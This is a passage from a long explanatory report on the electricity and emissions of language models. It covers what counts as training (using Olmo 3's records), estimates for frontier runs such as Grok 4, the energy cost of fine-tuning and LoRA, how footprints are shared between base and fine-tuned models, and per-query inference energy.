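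Active parameters are a better guide to training energy than total parameters, but they are not enough to predict it. Google's Switch Transformer has 1,500 billion parameters and activates 0.1% of them, or about 1.5 billion, roughly the same number as GShard. Training it took 179 MWh, more than seven times as much as GShard, because it performed about six times as many operations. Processing more text in training uses more energy, whatever the model's size. Among dense models, Google's chatbot Meena, with 2.6 billion parameters, took 232 MWh to train, while the largest T5, with 11 billion, took 86 MWh.

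A model's size is also an unreliable guide to how much energy inference uses. In their 88-model comparison, Luccioni and colleagues found that BLOOMz-7B used 0.104 kWh per 1,000 queries, while the largest Flan-T5 model used 0.083 kWh despite having more parameters (11 billion). They attribute the difference to the models' designs. Within the Flan-T5 family, the largest model has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest but used only about three times as much energy. The measurements include idle GPUs, which add a similar amount of power to every test and so probably hide part of the difference.

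Counting active parameters can also make a mixture of experts look more efficient than it is. Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters and activates about 13 billion for each token. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, it uses 615 Wh per 1,000 queries, while Llama 2 13B, a dense model with about as many active parameters, uses 26 Wh. This is probably because all of Mixtral's parameters have to be in memory even when most are inactive, which takes more than one chip. A busy commercial service could share those chips among many users, so the gap should be smaller there.

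Some published comparisons nevertheless assume that energy rises in proportion to active parameters. Garg and colleagues measured the emissions of their small models but calculated those of the large ones. They divided an estimate of 4.32 g of CO2e for a GPT-3 query of 100 tokens by GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, then multiplied the result by the active parameters of each large model (37 billion for DeepSeek R1 and 22 billion for Qwen3). At the average US carbon intensity, 4.32 g corresponds to about 12 Wh, dozens of times what Google and OpenAI report for a query today. The paper's claim that the small models emit up to 13,000 times less relies on this calculation and is probably far too high. The calculation does not affect the paper's finding that small models can match large ones on some tasks.

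### Models and systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. According to the Act's preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. ChatGPT is therefore a system, and the models that generate its answers are general-purpose models. A spam filter is also a system, but the classifier inside it is not a general-purpose model.

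The distinction matters because the Act requires developers to document training energy for general-purpose models but not for "high-risk" systems. Ebert and colleagues complain that the Act leaves the overlap between the two categories unclear.

In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. As a rough test, a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Because the test uses computation instead of parameters, GPT-3 would pass and GShard would not, on figures from Patterson and colleagues, even though GShard has over three times as many parameters. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and a model that passes the test but can do only one narrow task still falls outside the definition.

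Under the guidelines, a model that its original developer trains further after the main pretraining run is still the same model. On that reading, Llama 3.1 405B and its Instruct version are legally one model, although Meta lists them as two. If another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 10 million GPU-hours on the same chips, more than Meta used to train the 70-billion-parameter version from scratch. Nearly all fine-tuned versions shared online fall far below that threshold, so they are not legally new general-purpose models, even though each is a separate file that took energy to train.

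## What counts as training, and how much energy does each part use?

Training Olmo 3 32B took 1,423 MWh of electricity if "training" means only the main pretraining run. If it also includes running experiments and generating machine-written data to develop the model, the total is about 10,200 MWh. Both figures are based on records that Morrison, Smith and colleagues published in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the fullest public account of the energy used to make a language model. Morrison and Smith work at the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that built Olmo 3, so they had access to its logs. Most developers publish no energy figures, and those that do usually cover only the final training runs.

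### From pretraining to a finished model

Olmo 3's 7- and 32-billion-parameter models each have two finished versions. Instruct answers directly, while Think writes out its reasoning first.

In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in 6 trillion tokens of text. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens of curated data, and the developers ran it twice for the larger model. Long-context extension used another 50 billion tokens from longer texts.

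The later stages of training, called post-training, have three steps: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. Many of the prompts and example answers used in these stages are synthetic data, meaning text that a language model wrote for use in training.

The Instruct and Think versions split late in training. Both went through the same round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples, which Instruct was given because it improved its mathematics and code without making its answers longer. Instruct then had a second, much smaller round on ordinary instructions before preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, while Think went straight to those two stages.

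### How the total grows

The whole Olmo 3 project used about 12.3 GWh of electricity and emitted 4,251 tonnes of CO2e. Of those emissions, 2,757 tonnes came from development runs, 675 from generating synthetic data, 647 from the final training runs and 172 from manufacturing the chips. The next table covers only the 32-billion-parameter model and adds one item at a time.

| What "training" includes | Energy (MWh) | Carbon (tonnes) |
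|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,423 | 472 |
| + mid-training and long-context extension | 1,490 | 495 |
| + the shared fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 1,515 | 503 |
| + Think's own post-training | 1,613 | 536 |
| + Instruct's own post-training | 1,619 | 537 |
| + a share of the development runs | about 8,500 | about 2,830 |
| + a share of data generation | about 10,200 | about 3,390 |
| + a share of chip manufacturing | about 10,200 | about 3,530 |

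Because Morrison and colleagues do not divide the last three items between the two model sizes, the table assigns the larger model 83% of each, its share of the energy used in the final runs. Another rule would change these rows, but not the overall pattern. Including the development runs matters much more than including mid-training or fine-tuning. Adding the development runs multiplies the total by five, whereas adding every later stage of the final runs raises the pretraining figure by only 14%.

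Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. Morrison and colleagues sampled the power of the H100 chips several times a second, then multiplied it by 1.74 for other computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. More than half of the 12.3 GWh comes from those two multipliers. The synthetic data came from the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee, whose AMD chips each contain two processors that software treats as separate GPUs. They assumed 200 W for each processor. Their figure of 675 tonnes matches a calculation using the Texas cluster's overhead, PUE and carbon intensity, so it is a rough estimate of what Frontier emitted.

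GPU-hours would also misstate each part's share of the energy here. Data generation took 37% of the project's GPU-hours but about 17% of its electricity, because each AMD processor drew a third as much power as a busy H100. Even on the H100s, average draw was 620 to 649 W in pretraining but 272 to 361 W in preference optimisation.

### Inference inside training

The 32-billion-parameter Think model's own post-training took 98,464 kWh, about 17 times the 5,659 kWh used for Instruct's. Nearly all of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which one group of chips (the generator) produces attempts at each problem and another (the trainer) adjusts the parameters.

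Think's attempts are long because they contain its reasoning. They averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768, and the developers also ran more rounds of training than they did for Instruct. Think's trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens, 33 times as many as Instruct's. Producing the attempts took an estimated 85,817 kWh, or 87% of the energy of Think's own post-training, based on 600 W per chip. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning and by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions, compared with the models after preference optimisation.

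The ratio of 17 applies only to the larger model; for the 7-billion-parameter models, it is 1.8. It also leaves out the fine-tuning on reasoning examples, which Morrison and colleagues count as part of the shared base. Counting that stage as post-training for both versions lowers the larger model's ratio to about 4. Both versions also needed the same pretraining, so the final runs behind Think used only 6% more energy in total than those behind Instruct. It would therefore be wrong to say that reasoning models take 17 times as much energy to train, even for Olmo 3.

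Generating attempts for reinforcement learning and writing synthetic data are both the same kind of computing as answering users' questions. If the chips generating attempts also drew 600 W each in the development runs, that work used about 1,140 MWh across the project. Writing synthetic data used about 2,030 MWh. Together they account for roughly a quarter of the 12.3 GWh used to make Olmo 3.

This quarter counts as training if energy is sorted by purpose, since no user ever saw the output, but it could just as reasonably count as inference if energy is sorted by type of computing. A company's published split between training and inference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule it used. Adding a training total from one source to an inference total from another could count this work twice or miss it.

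Morrison and colleagues expect it to grow. When developers train models to use software tools, each attempt is a long series of actions and results, which could contain many times more tokens than an ordinary conversation.

### Development runs

Development took 82.2% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours, excluding data generation. It included failed runs, searches for good settings, trials of different data mixtures, and ablations, in which researchers remove one component to see how much it contributed.

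| Stage | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training, long-context extension and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21 | 278 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 2 | 65 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82.2% |

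Pretraining makes up 86% of the GPU-hours in the final runs, but only about half once development is included. The other stages look small in the final runs because each run is short, but the developers may have tried dozens of versions first. Reinforcement learning, for example, makes up 8% of the GPU-hours in the final runs and 17% of the total including development.

Development took a smaller share, about 50%, in earlier OLMo models with up to 13 billion active parameters, according to *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), which Morrison and Strubell co-wrote. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Their data only partly support this, because the development share would still be 79% without supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.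 Most of the increase therefore came from pretraining, mid-training and the search for good data mixtures.

They also report that Olmo 3's emissions were roughly eight times the 493 tonnes of the earlier series. Some of the increase comes from a change in method, because the earlier study did not count the servers' other equipment. Multiplying the earlier total by 1.74 to account for this equipment would lower the ratio to about five.

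### Experiments at commercial companies

Olmo 3 is a research project, so its developers might experiment more or less than a company selling a product. The best evidence on companies comes from Denain and Wu's (2026) study for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. It compares what three developers spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

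| Company | Research computing (US dollars) | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | 216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | 141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figure for OpenAI is an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs by dividing the number of operations needed to train each model by the number a chip performs per hour in practice, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later.

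The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving all Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers the share to about 12%.

Excluding data generation, development used 82.2% of Olmo 3's electricity and final runs used 17.8%. The final runs' share is within the range for the three companies' spending, but this is only a rough comparison because the companies' remaining spending includes synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. Including data generation lowers the final runs' share of Olmo 3's electricity to about 16%, which is still within the range.

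Experiments also make up a smaller share of computing operations than of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently, since the chips wait between jobs and some jobs fail, so each dollar buys fewer operations. Morrison and colleagues mistakenly take this to mean that development's share would be even larger if measured in operations. Experiments' share of energy is probably also smaller than their share of spending, because waiting chips draw less power. For Olmo 3 the difference is slight, with development taking 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the chips' energy.

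These findings replace a lower estimate that was reasonable at the time, when it was based on older models such as GPT-3, BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the total computing for a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2. The newer ratios are 5.6 for Olmo 3, measured in GPU-hours, and between 4 and 10 for the three companies, measured in spending.

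### Estimates for the largest models

For the largest commercial models, outsiders have to estimate even the final run. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It starts from 246 million H100-hours and multiplies them by four factors:

246 million hours × 700 W × 2.03 (other equipment) × 1.2 (PUE) × 0.75 (average power as a share of peak) ≈ 315 GWh

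Epoch AI gives the result as 310 GWh, about 190 times the energy used in the final runs behind Olmo 3 32B Think and 25 times that used in the entire Olmo 3 project.

The conversion from GPU-hours to energy is fairly reliable. It implies about 8.5 kW for every eight chips before cooling. Newkirk and colleagues' model of an H100 server in training gives 7.3 kW, which rises to a close 8.3 kW after adding Epoch AI's 14% for equipment outside the server. The number of GPU-hours is much less certain. Epoch AI derived it from what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much more training Grok 4 received, based on public xAI statements that Epoch AI describes as "often vague".

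Stanford HAI's estimate of 72,816 tons for Grok 4 would correspond to about 149 GWh at the carbon intensity Epoch AI used for gas power, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. Stanford HAI puts Grok 3 at 59,200 tons, GPT-4 at 5,184 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 at 597. Its figure for Llama 3.1 405B, 8,930 tons, is the one Meta reported, so the list mixes developers' own numbers with outside estimates. Epoch AI's method gives about 39 GWh for Llama 3.1 405B, an eighth of its figure for Grok 4.

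Little information is available about models released since then. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Ostrovsky (2026) still used it as the example of a frontier model in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10²⁷ operations for two newer models, Anthropic's Mythos and one known as Spud. The commenter assumes that each company used 300 MW for three months, which would come to about 650 GWh at constant full power. This is an informed but unconfirmed guess about how much computing the companies could have set aside for one run.

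Trends suggest a figure of similar size. Epoch AI, working with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that the power needed for the largest runs had grown 2.2-fold a year and their duration by 26% to 50% a year. The energy per run has therefore roughly tripled each year. If Grok 4 was typical of the largest runs in mid-2025, the largest a year later would have used around 900 GWh.

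The estimate for Grok 4 is at least plausible when compared with OpenAI's total computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), that capacity grew from about 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and the company divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users. An average of 1.2 GW, running at full power all year, would use about 10,500 GWh, half of it for research. If final runs took a tenth of the research energy, the same as their share of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, all of the company's final runs in 2025 together used about 500 GWh. Real use was probably lower, since no fleet runs at full power all year. The remaining 4,700 GWh or so of research energy would not appear in the footprint of any final run.

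### Who should carry the cost of shared experiments?

A developer could object that the lessons from its experiments remain useful for later models, so counting every experiment toward the one model they led to overstates that model's footprint. Patterson and colleagues made this argument about the search behind the five-car claim. Some evidence for it comes from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which describes companies running large numbers of experiments on training methods that should also inform later pretraining runs.

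The objection is strongest against company-wide figures. Denain and Wu's shares imply a multiplier of 4 to 10, which would turn Grok 4's 310 GWh into 1,400 to 3,200 GWh. That range would be a guess at the energy a company used for research over some period, and only part of it would belong to Grok 4, because the multiplier includes basic research and models that were never released. xAI was also not one of the three companies they covered.

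The objection is weaker against the Olmo 3 figures, because Morrison and colleagues attribute the experiments to the whole family of models and not to one model. If everything learned in developing Olmo 3 served four generations of models equally, Olmo 3's share of its own development runs would be about 690 tonnes, still slightly more than the 647 tonnes from its final runs. It would also take on a share of the experiments behind earlier models, though these were much smaller. Reuse on this scale would greatly reduce the development figure, but would not justify leaving it out.

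Learning from other companies doesn't seem to remove the need for experiments either. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to copy what works and spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and the evidence is limited because it covers only three companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that both companies still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can learn from larger rivals.

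Dividing the emissions of shared hardware in proportion to use is already normal. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) divides the yearly emissions of part of a French supercomputer among its users by GPU-hour. Lucie, a 7-billion-parameter model, used about 5% of the GPU-hours and was assigned 21 tonnes of emissions, including a share of those from making the equipment. Developers could divide the emissions of shared experiments among models in the same way, provided that they record which experiments contributed to which models.

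Léobet and colleagues count the pretraining campaign, so their 21 tonnes for Lucie should not be compared with Olmo 3's 4,251. The nearest equivalent is the 101 tonnes from pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. That pretraining took fewer than half as many GPU-hours as Lucie's but ran on Texan electricity, which emits about 15 times as much carbon per kWh as France's.

How much of the shared work to include also depends on the decision the figure will inform. Once the developers had the shared 32-billion-parameter base, producing the Instruct version took another 5.7 MWh, plus the energy for experiments specific to it. This additional energy is the relevant amount when deciding whether to release one more version, while the full 12.3 GWh is relevant when deciding whether to build a new family of models.

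## How much energy does fine-tuning add?

Fine-tuning a language model once usually takes less than 2% of the energy used to pretrain it, and often less than 0.1%. Published figures for a single run of supervised fine-tuning range from about 1 Wh, for a small model and a few thousand sentence pairs, to about 12,400 kWh, for Olmo 3 32B. Companies, researchers and hobbyists who adapt someone else's model tend to run much smaller fine-tuning jobs than its developers do.

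### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning continues ordinary training on new data and adjusts every parameter. The usual alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls the standard approach for large models. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. To each matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, multiplied by a constant γ:

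W′ = W + γBA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million parameters. With a "rank" of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% as many as W. The result is a small file, called an adapter, that works only alongside the original model.

LoRA mainly saves memory. For each parameter it adjusts, the training software typically stores a gradient (how much the error would change if the parameter did) and two running averages of past gradients. At common levels of precision, these take 12 bytes, on top of 2 bytes for the parameter itself. Full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB, more than one 80 GB A100 chip can hold, while LoRA needs little more than the 16 GB for the model. This lets a hobbyist fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB gaming card. A variant called QLoRA shrinks the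 original parameters to 4 bits each, but *EURO-5K* (Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues, 2026) notes that it takes more computing time because the chip has to convert them back before using them.

LoRA saves much less computation than memory. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, counts the multiplications needed to train on one token with one matrix W, which has N rows and N columns. Running the token through W takes N² multiplications, passing the error signal back to earlier layers takes another N², and working out how to change W takes N² more. LoRA avoids only the last step, because the token and the error signal still go through the whole model. The adapter adds 6NR multiplications, where R is the rank, so the total is 2N² + 6NR, compared with 3N² for full fine-tuning. In the example above, LoRA trains 0.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning but uses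 67% as much computation.

Even that saving can disappear. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed both methods on an A100 with models of 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters. LoRA took 11% to 47% longer per step because the chip ran the adapters as extra small operations, one after another. Ko did not measure energy, and expects LoRA to be faster on much larger models. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, suggest that training 99% fewer parameters could cut energy substantially, but for the same number of steps, the arithmetic supports a cut of at most about a third.

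LoRA may also need more steps. In *Towards EnergyGPT*, Chebbi and Kolade (2025) adapted Llama 3.1 8B to the energy industry with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, using the same data and four A100s. Full fine-tuning took 3,040 steps and LoRA took 4,400, with each run stopped when its error on held-out text levelled off. Each LoRA step needed two-thirds as much computation, so the LoRA run needed nearly as much in total as full fine-tuning. Human experts rated the technical quality of the fully fine-tuned model's answers at 4.76 out of 10, against 4.03 for LoRA and 3.83 for the original model, although LoRA did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Chebbi and Kolade had added adapters only to the model's attention layers. Thinking Machines found that this works poorly, and that LoRA with adapters on every layer matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

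### Measurements from BERT to Olmo 3

*Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2023) measured the energy used to pretrain BERT from scratch and to fine-tune it on eight datasets, all on the same machine with Nvidia RTX 8000 chips. The researchers raised the readings from CodeCarbon, a software tool, by 5.9% to match a meter at the wall. Pretraining used 368 kWh. Fine-tuning runs ranged from 0.008 kWh in one minute to 0.94 kWh in just under two hours, so pretraining used as much energy as about 400 to 45,000 fine-tuning runs.

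The number of tokens in a dataset was a good guide to energy use, but the number of examples was a poor one. The token count has to include padding, the filler that software adds to short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, has 433,000 examples, and SQuAD, a set of questions about passages, has 98,000. But SQuAD's texts came to 336 tokens each after padding, compared with 90 for MNLI. Fine-tuning with two passes through SQuAD therefore processed 56% as many tokens as three passes through MNLI, and it used 57% as much energy. Hardware also mattered. Running the MNLI job on an A100 GPU cut its energy use from 0.94 kWh to 0.36 kWh.

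The same pattern holds for much larger models. The next table uses the records that Morrison and colleagues published for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 on H100 chips. The figures include the energy used by the rest of the data centre.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Dataset (billion tokens) | Energy (kWh) | kWh per billion parameters per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.7 | 196 | 16.5 |
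| 7 | 22.7 | 2,894 | 18.2 |
| 32 | 1.7 | 875 | 16.1 |
| 32 | 22.1 | 12,417 | 17.6 |

The last column barely changes, so multiplying model size by tokens predicts the energy well on this cluster. Pretraining the same models took only about 7 kWh by this measure. Fine-tuning may have taken more because the developers went through the data more than once, which would raise the energy but not the size of the dataset.

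Few energy measurements exist for smaller jobs on current open models. Chebbi and Kolade had no power readings, and *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025), a study of a gaming card, calculates energy from an assumed power draw. The table below gives rough estimates based on running times. It assumes that chips drew their rated power, and multiplies the result by about 2.09, the factor Morrison and colleagues used to account for other equipment and cooling. Both assumptions probably make the figures too high, especially for a single workstation.

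| Job | Chips and time | Estimated energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B with LoRA (Ko) | One A6000, 7.3 hours | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA variants, on financial data | Four A5000s, 14 to 16 hours | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning on 2.2 billion tokens (Chebbi and Kolade) | Four A100s, 6 days | 480 |

The running time in the middle row comes from *FinLoRA* (2025). The Olmo 3 rate would give about 300 kWh on the newer H100s for the last row, which is reasonably close to the figure in the table.

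A small model can use more energy than a large one if it trains for longer. In *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, Ribeiro, Moreira and colleagues (2026) trained models of 135 and 360 million parameters to spot anomalies in server logs. They simulated federated learning, in which many computers train on their own data and share only the updates. With 100 steps per computer in each round, the runs took more than 6.9 kWh on an A40 chip, above the estimate for Ko's 7-billion-parameter model. With 10 steps they took less than 1 kWh, and accuracy was about the same. On two of the three chips, the extra steps used most of the energy and barely improved accuracy. Each setting ran only once, however, and accuracy on the A100 was lower throughout for reasons the researchers had not resolved. Koniaris and colleagues likewise found that models learning to detect reporting duties in EU law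 gained little beyond about 3,000 examples.

Few people get the settings right the first time, so the number of trial runs matters as much as the length of each one. All the runs for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning took 14 times the GPU-hours of the final ones. A company with a tested recipe needs fewer trial runs. For example, Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so other users can skip part of the search for good settings.

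### Why there is no standard ratio

It would be convenient to add a fixed percentage to a model's pretraining energy for fine-tuning, but the published cases differ far too much.

| Model | Fine-tuning (kWh) | Pretraining or shared base (kWh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smallest dataset | 0.008 | 368 | 0.002% |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.94 | 368 | 0.25% |
| Olmo 3 32B, Instruct stages | 5,659 | 1,514,671 | 0.4% |
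| Olmo 3 7B, Instruct stages | 4,646 | 315,366 | 1.5% |
| BLOOMz-560M | 543 | 10,505 | 5% |
| BLOOMz-7B | 7,571 | 51,686 | 15% |

Fine-tuning energy depends on how much data the fine-tuner chooses to use, a separate decision from how long the original developer pretrained the model. BLOOMz-7B and Olmo 3 7B are about the same size, but Olmo's base model took six times as much energy to pretrain as BLOOMz's. BLOOMz's fine-tuning energy would be 2.4% of the energy used to pretrain Olmo's base model.

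Methods and definitions also affect the ratio. Luccioni and colleagues took BLOOMz's pretraining energy from its developers' logs but estimated the fine-tuning energy from the chips' rated power, so their 15% is probably too high. For Olmo 3 32B, the ratio is 0.4% if fine-tuning on reasoning examples is counted as part of the shared base, and 2% if it is counted as fine-tuning.

### Thousands of small jobs

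Bahi and colleagues suggest that the many versions trained by companies and individuals may add up to a "non-trivial" amount of energy, but they give no figure. Meta reports 1.46 million GPU-hours for training the original Llama 3.1 8B, or about 2,130 MWh with the same assumptions as above. Fine-tuning 10,000 versions of it would use the same amount of energy in total if each version took an average of about 213 kWh.

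| Typical job | Runs per version | Energy for 10,000 versions (MWh) | Compared with training the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kWh (one card, 7 hours) | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 30 kWh (four cards, 15 hours) | 10 | 3,000 | 1.4 times |
| 480 kWh (four A100s, 6 days) | 10 | 48,000 | 23 times |

In the middle case, one version and its nine trial runs take 300 kWh, or 0.014% of the energy for the original, so about 7,100 versions would use as much energy as the original. The last case is an upper limit, because few organisations have two billion tokens of specialised text. The number of versions is the least certain input. Luccioni and colleagues report that BLOOMz-7B had about 606,000 downloads by November 2023. But most people who download a model probably never train it, and companies have no reason to announce the versions they keep private.

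### Does a fine-tuned model inherit its base model's footprint?

Anyone reporting the footprint of a fine-tuned model has to decide how much of the pretraining to count. Luccioni and colleagues count all of it, which gives BLOOMz-7B a total of 59,257 kWh. The fine-tuner could also count a share, or none. The table applies each rule to the final runs of the two 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, which actually used 1,619 MWh. The split by use assumes, for illustration, that Instruct handles three-quarters of the queries.

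| Rule | Instruct (MWh) | Think (MWh) | Sum (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each inherits the base in full | 1,520 | 1,613 | 3,133 |
| Equal shares | 763 | 856 | 1,619 |
| Shares in proportion to use | 1,142 | 477 | 1,619 |
| Neither inherits anything | 6 | 98 | 104 |

Instruct's figure varies by a factor of nearly 270, although the model itself is unchanged. Full inheritance measures how much energy it took to produce the model from nothing, but the results for different models cannot be added together. If all 10,000 versions of Llama 3.1 8B inherited its training in full, their reported totals would add up to about 21 million MWh, although the training run used only about 2,130 MWh.

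Sharing in proportion to use avoids this, as long as the original developer subtracts whatever it passes on to others. Léobet and colleagues divided a supercomputer's emissions in much the same way, but a computing centre knows who its users are. Nobody knows how many versions of an open model exist or how many queries each one receives. Every new version would also lower the shares of all the earlier ones, so a footprint published on the day of release would soon be out of date.

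Counting none of the base model's energy makes sense when deciding whether to fine-tune an existing model. In public accounts, it works only if the original developer reports that energy. Otherwise, 94% of the energy in the Olmo example goes unreported. This approach also ignores that demand for fine-tuned versions gives developers a reason to train new base models. The safest practice is to publish two figures, one for fine-tuning, including its trial runs, and one for the base model, so that readers can choose whether to add them.

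### When fine-tuning saves energy

A small fine-tuned model can replace a large general one for a fixed task such as sorting customer reviews. Fine-tuning then pays for itself after this number of queries:

Queries to break even = fine-tuning energy ÷ (energy per query of the general model − energy per query of the small model)

Wang and colleagues measured 0.65 to 1.24 Wh per 1,000 queries for fine-tuned BERT models. The table therefore uses 1 Wh per 1,000 queries for a small model and compares it with the T5 models on the AI Energy Score leaderboard, which use 2.22 to 27.79 Wh. The BLOOMz-7B comparison uses older averages from Luccioni and colleagues, which are 104 Wh for BLOOMz-7B and 2 Wh for a specialised classifier. The assumed energy for fine-tuning the small model is 0.94 kWh, the amount BERT used on MNLI, and the table also shows the effect of 14 runs instead of one.

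| General model replaced | Saving per 1,000 queries (Wh) | Break-even, one run | Break-even, 14 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest T5 | 1.2 | 770,000 | 10.8 million |
| Largest T5 | 26.8 | 35,000 | 490,000 |
| BLOOMz-7B | 102 | 9,200 | 129,000 |

These figures combine measurements from different chips, and the leaderboard counts only the GPU's energy, so they are accurate only to within perhaps a factor of a few. A busy website could pass most of these thresholds within days, while an office that sorts a hundred emails a day might never reach them. The count starts again whenever the model is retrained on newer data.

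The small model also has to be good enough at the task. Garg and colleagues found that it was not for two of the six tasks they tested, step-by-step reasoning and writing code. Their comparison leaves out the energy used for fine-tuning, but the table suggests that this matters little for heavily used models.

Idle hardware can cancel the saving. The eight-chip H100 server that Newkirk and colleagues measured drew about 1.8 kW when idle, or 43 kWh a day. If a company kept such a server running only for its classifier, the classifier would have to answer about 1.6 million queries a day to save as much energy as the server uses when idle, even if it replaced the largest T5. A classifier of BERT's size can instead run on an ordinary computer or share a machine with other programs. Larger models fine-tuned with LoRA can also share a server, because it can hold one copy of the base model with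 many adapters and answer queries for all of them together.

Developers can also shrink the base model before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used 188 kWh to train DistilBERT, a smaller model that imitates BERT. That is about half of BERT's pretraining energy. Fine-tuning DistilBERT took about half as much energy as fine-tuning BERT. They estimate that it takes 86 fine-tuning jobs the size of MNLI to save the energy used in the extra training, but the figure is about 410 based on their own measurements (0.94 kWh per job for BERT and 0.48 kWh for DistilBERT).

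## How much energy does one use of a model take?

A short exchange with a mainstream chatbot uses roughly 0.2 to 0.4 watt-hours of electricity. A long answer from a reasoning model uses several watt-hours, and a session with a coding agent can use tens or hundreds. Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens the model processes, many of which the user never sees.

### From prompt to answer

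*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026), a review of 123 studies, divides inference into two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. The chip can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. It stores the intermediate results in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid computing them again. In the second stage, called decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the cache from memory.

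A chip that serves one person at a time spends nearly all its time waiting for the model's parameters to arrive from memory. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) counts two operations per active parameter for each token, so a dense model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 billion operations per token. An H100 chip can perform about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and would finish that arithmetic in 0.07 milliseconds. But the parameters fill 70 GB of memory at that precision, and the chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so fetching them takes about 21 milliseconds, or 300 times as long.

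Commercial services therefore process many requests together, which engineers call batching. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to write one token of every answer in the batch. Leaving out the caches, the energy for one answer is approximately:

Energy per answer ≈ chip power × time to fetch the parameters × output tokens ÷ batch size

At 700 W, a 300-token answer takes about 1.2 Wh when processed alone and 0.04 Wh in a batch of 30. Doubling the length of the answer or the size of the model doubles the energy. Doubling the batch halves the energy per answer, but the saving shrinks as batches grow because each conversation has its own cache to fetch. In this example, the saving would end at a batch of about 300, when the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. Larger batches also make each user wait longer, so operators can't choose a batch size on efficiency alone.

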